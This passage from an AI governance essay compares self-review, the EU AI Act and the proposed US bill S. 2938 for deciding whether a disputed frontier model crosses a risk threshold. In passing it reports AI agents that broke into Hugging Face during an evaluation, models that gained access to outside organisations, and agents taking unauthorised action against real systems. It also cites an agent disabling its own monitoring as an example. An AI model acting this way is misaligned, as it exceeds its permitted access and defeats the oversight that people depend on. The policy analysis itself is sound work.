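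This is still a large improvement on self-review, because the Commission has no model to sell. Its conflicts of interest are political. It may want European companies to have access to the best models, or fear American retaliation if it fines an American company. Officials who have publicly opened a case may also be reluctant to admit that it was weak. Critics have long made the same complaint about European competition law, that the Commission investigates, prosecutes and judges. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar Italian arrangement in *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011) because a court could fully review the fine.

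Court review works well for fines, because a company that wins can get its money back. As in the United States, it does less for an outsider who objects when officials decide not to act on a model, because she would struggle to show that the decision directly concerned her.

The Commission could separate the functions further without new legislation by appointing outside experts for every disputed evaluation, publishing their conclusion and explaining any decision to depart from it. The same officials would still choose the experts, but they would find it harder to ignore an unwelcome conclusion.

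### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, The Brussels Times reported in *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* that the panel had 60 members and had held its first meeting. The Commission had also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more plausible because 29 August was a Saturday.

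The first serious cases concern the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, and the Anthropic models that gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reviewer that relies on developers' reports will therefore miss any incidents the developers haven't noticed.

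According to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. That would be about five months after the Hugging Face attack. As of early December, no designation under Article 52, ruling on a rebuttal or fine under Article 101 appears to be public.

The Commission designated ChatGPT in August as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users for ChatGPT search, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The decision was easy because the reported figure was more than three times the Act's threshold of 45 million. It did not establish anything about the capabilities of the models behind the service.

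### Congress as the consequence authority

S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would divide the powers more sharply. The statute would set the trigger at more than 10^26 training operations. The Department of Energy would test the models and report, and Congress would decide what to do about the models.

Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, the Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. The programme would run classified tests, try to break the models' safeguards, arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days of enactment, the Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options such as licensing, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

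The Department could not block a dangerous model. A developer could release its model as long as it took part in the programme and handed over the code, data, weights and other material that the Department requested. If the tests showed that the model could help build a weapon, the developer could still release it lawfully under this bill while Congress debated a response.

Under this arrangement, the reviewers don't decide the consequence, which should make them less afraid to report bad news. But Congress doesn't have to respond. The Department also isn't fully disinterested. It runs the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and in 2025 one of them, Los Alamos, agreed to run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer.

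The Department could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but the change would take effect only if both chambers passed a resolution approving it and the resolution became law. This rule applies to the compute threshold, while changing the bill's separate definition of superintelligence would take an ordinary amendment.

Some of the findings would also be hard to interpret. The bill counts any behaviour contrary to a designer's or operator's instructions as a "loss-of-control scenario", so a chatbot that answered in English after its operator told it to use French would qualify. The Department would need to separate such trivial cases from serious ones, such as an agent that disables its own monitoring. Otherwise, its reports would alarm Congress about almost every model.

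### One disputed model under three procedures

Suppose a developer has trained a new model that its engineers already use to write the company's software. The developer says the model is 10% below the relevant threshold, while an outside tester with temporary access puts it 20% above. The threshold is a score on a hacking test under the company's own policy, 10^25 training operations in the EU, and 10^26 under S. 2938. The two compute estimates differ because only the tester counted the computing power used to generate synthetic training data.

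#### Self-review

Under a policy like OpenAI's, the tester has to persuade the developer's staff, who can rerun the hacking test, decide that the tester used an unrealistic setup, or accept the result. No rule specifies how strong the tester's evidence must be. The engineers continue to use the model unless the company tells them to stop, and the company has no deadline for deciding.

The tester can't appeal. The developer's board might review the decision but doesn't have to, and the tester's contract may limit what she can publish. In California, the attorney general could intervene if the company had broken its published framework or misled the public about it, but an honest misjudgement would not be enough.

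#### The EU

The developer believes its model is below the 10^25 threshold, so it sends no notice. The tester can complain to the AI Office or take her evidence to the scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that the model is above the threshold, so she doesn't need to prove it.

The Commission then asks for the training records. Under its guidelines, private synthetic data counts, so the tester's method is correct. If the records support her figure of 1.2 × 10^25, the legal presumption applies and the developer must show that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer's figure of 0.9 × 10^25 is within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts, which may protect it from a fine for its original estimate. But that margin would not keep the model below the threshold once the correct total was known.

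If the records support the developer instead, the Commission can still designate the model because of its abilities, but it has to justify the designation under the Act's criteria.

Internal use is the hardest part of the case. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules will not apply during testing but will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers dispute that reading. Engineers who use a model for daily work are doing more than testing it, but they haven't released it. The Act's explanatory notes say that duties should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.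 A company whose engineers use the model to build its commercial products would have a weak claim to the exemption, but no court has settled the question.

The Commission can order interim measures if it finds an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement of the Act. If the developer had broken no rule, the Commission could not use this power, however alarming the tester's results were. Here the missing notice might count as the infringement. The regulation mentions keeping a model off the market as one possible measure, but it is unclear whether the Commission could stop engineers from using it. The regulation also sets no expiry date for interim measures.

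The developer would have two months to challenge a designation, which would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. Earlier cases suggest that a ruling might take from eight months to more than two years. The retailer Zalando sued over its designation under the Digital Services Act in June 2023 and lost in September 2025. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation under the Digital Markets Act, which has a very similar presumption and rebuttal, and lost in eight months under a fast procedure. Rebuttals can succeed, though. In 2023 the Commission agreed not to designate Gmail and two other services under that Act, although they met its thresholds.

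#### S. 2938

If Congress had enacted S. 2938, the tester could warn the Department of Energy, but the bill gives her no formal way to start a case. The Department would also face a circular problem, because developers must hand over their records only if they have a model above 10^26 operations, and the Department needs those records to find out whether this developer has one. The EU avoids this by letting the Commission request documents from any provider of a general-purpose model.

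The Department would probably need a court's help to obtain the records or a fine. The government would then have to prove that the model was over the threshold. The bill doesn't specify whether synthetic data counts, so the judge might have to decide how to count before anyone could calculate the total. It is also unclear whether the fine is civil or criminal. In a civil case, the government would normally have to show that its claim was more likely true than not. In a criminal case, it would have to prove its claim beyond reasonable doubt. The developer could probably demand a jury in either case, because the Supreme Court required one for certain civil penalties in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).

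Meanwhile, the engineers could continue to use the model, because the bill's ban on unapproved deployment covers only access given "outside the custody of the developer". But the developer must join the testing programme once it takes steps to begin a training run, so fines could build up while the model was only in internal use. If a court decided after 200 days that the developer should have joined at the start, the minimum fine would be $200 million. This risk gives a cautious developer a strong reason to join even if it thinks its model is below the threshold.

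The bill has no appeal clause. The developer could defend itself in the penalty case and appeal to a higher court under general law. It would have more trouble challenging an unfavourable test report, because courts usually review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences, and the report has none.

| Question | Self-review | EU procedure | S. 2938, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The tester must persuade the developer | The Commission must show that the model is over the line; the provider must then show that it poses no systemic risk | The government must show that the model is over the line |
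| What happens in the meantime? | Internal use continues unless the developer stops it | Internal use may continue; interim measures need urgency and an apparent infringement | Internal use continues, but fines may build up |
| How long does it take? | As long as the developer chooses | Probably months to investigate, and up to several years with appeals | Months or years in court; no deadline for Congress |
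| Who hears an appeal? | The developer's board, if it wants to | The General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law | Federal courts, under general law |

All three procedures deal poorly with a model already in use inside the company. This gap is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an evaluation, and OpenAI had not deliberately given them access to outside systems. A rule that takes effect at release would start too late to prevent that kind of harm.

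### Do separate bodies cause delay and deadlock?

If every body must agree to a restriction, dividing the powers protects developers from false alarms but can make it too hard to restrict anything. Suppose two bodies must agree. Each recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time and mistakes a safe one for dangerous 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would restrict 64% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones. If a third body with the same record also had to agree, the figures would fall to about 51% and 0.1%.

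A legislature can reduce this problem by allowing the first body to impose a short restriction alone. In the example, a temporary hold would stop 80% of dangerous models immediately. It would also stop 10% of safe ones, but the second body would release nine out of ten of those after its review, so most of their developers would lose only a few weeks. The second body would still wrongly release some dangerous models, so the hold solves the delay but doesn't make the final decision more accurate.

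A temporary hold needs an end date, or officials could use it as a ban without ever proving their case. American judges can issue an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. The EU's interim measures for AI would be fairer with a similar limit.

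If a hold has a fixed end date, a developer could withhold records until it expired. The law could prevent this by not counting days when the reviewer lacked access it had asked for. Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 days would give reviewers a realistic amount of time, although models now come out so quickly that reviewers might still be testing one when its successor appeared. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about 11 weeks apart.

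Graded consequences also help, because a mild measure needs less evidence than a severe one. An official with a reasonable suspicion might be able to order better monitoring and stop a company from giving more employees access to a model. A confirmed finding might block the model's release, and only a court could impose prison or dissolution. The EU already works partly this way. Once a model is classified, its provider must test it and report incidents, but a recall requires a further decision. In September 2025, the WHO's rules added "pandemic emergency" as a more serious category than an ordinary international emergency.

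Deadlock is most likely when the last body to act is a legislature. A law could copy the default in the Congressional Review Act, so that the Department's recommended safeguards would take effect after, say, 60 days unless Congress voted to stop them.

### Who takes the blame, and who keeps the secrets?

When several bodies share a decision, each can blame another for a disaster. The panel could say it had sent an alert, the reviewer could say the evidence was incomplete, and the legislature could say nobody had asked it to act. A single agency is easier to hold to account. But Tedros's mpox decision shows that responsibility can stay clear when powers are divided, if one named person decides and the experts' disagreement is public. An AI law could require each body to publish its finding, the date and its reasons, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

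A more difficult objection is that a model's weights could leak, since every additional organisation with a copy is another target for thieves. Switching off the developer's records of an evaluation makes the test more trustworthy, but also removes evidence that could help trace a theft. The Commission could require its own evaluators to keep a sealed record that the developer could see only after a suspected leak.

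More testing also gives models more chances to cause harm. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. An independent reviewer therefore needs security at least as good as the developer's, which will be expensive.

The three bodies need different levels of access. A trigger authority can act on a tester's warning or a whistleblower's documents. Only the review authority needs to run the model, and it could often do so on the developer's premises without taking a copy. The consequence authority needs the verdict, the reviewers' confidence in it and enough of their reasoning to choose a response. Dividing the work this way could give fewer people access to the model's weights than a single large agency whose investigators, lawyers and senior officials all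 opened the same files.
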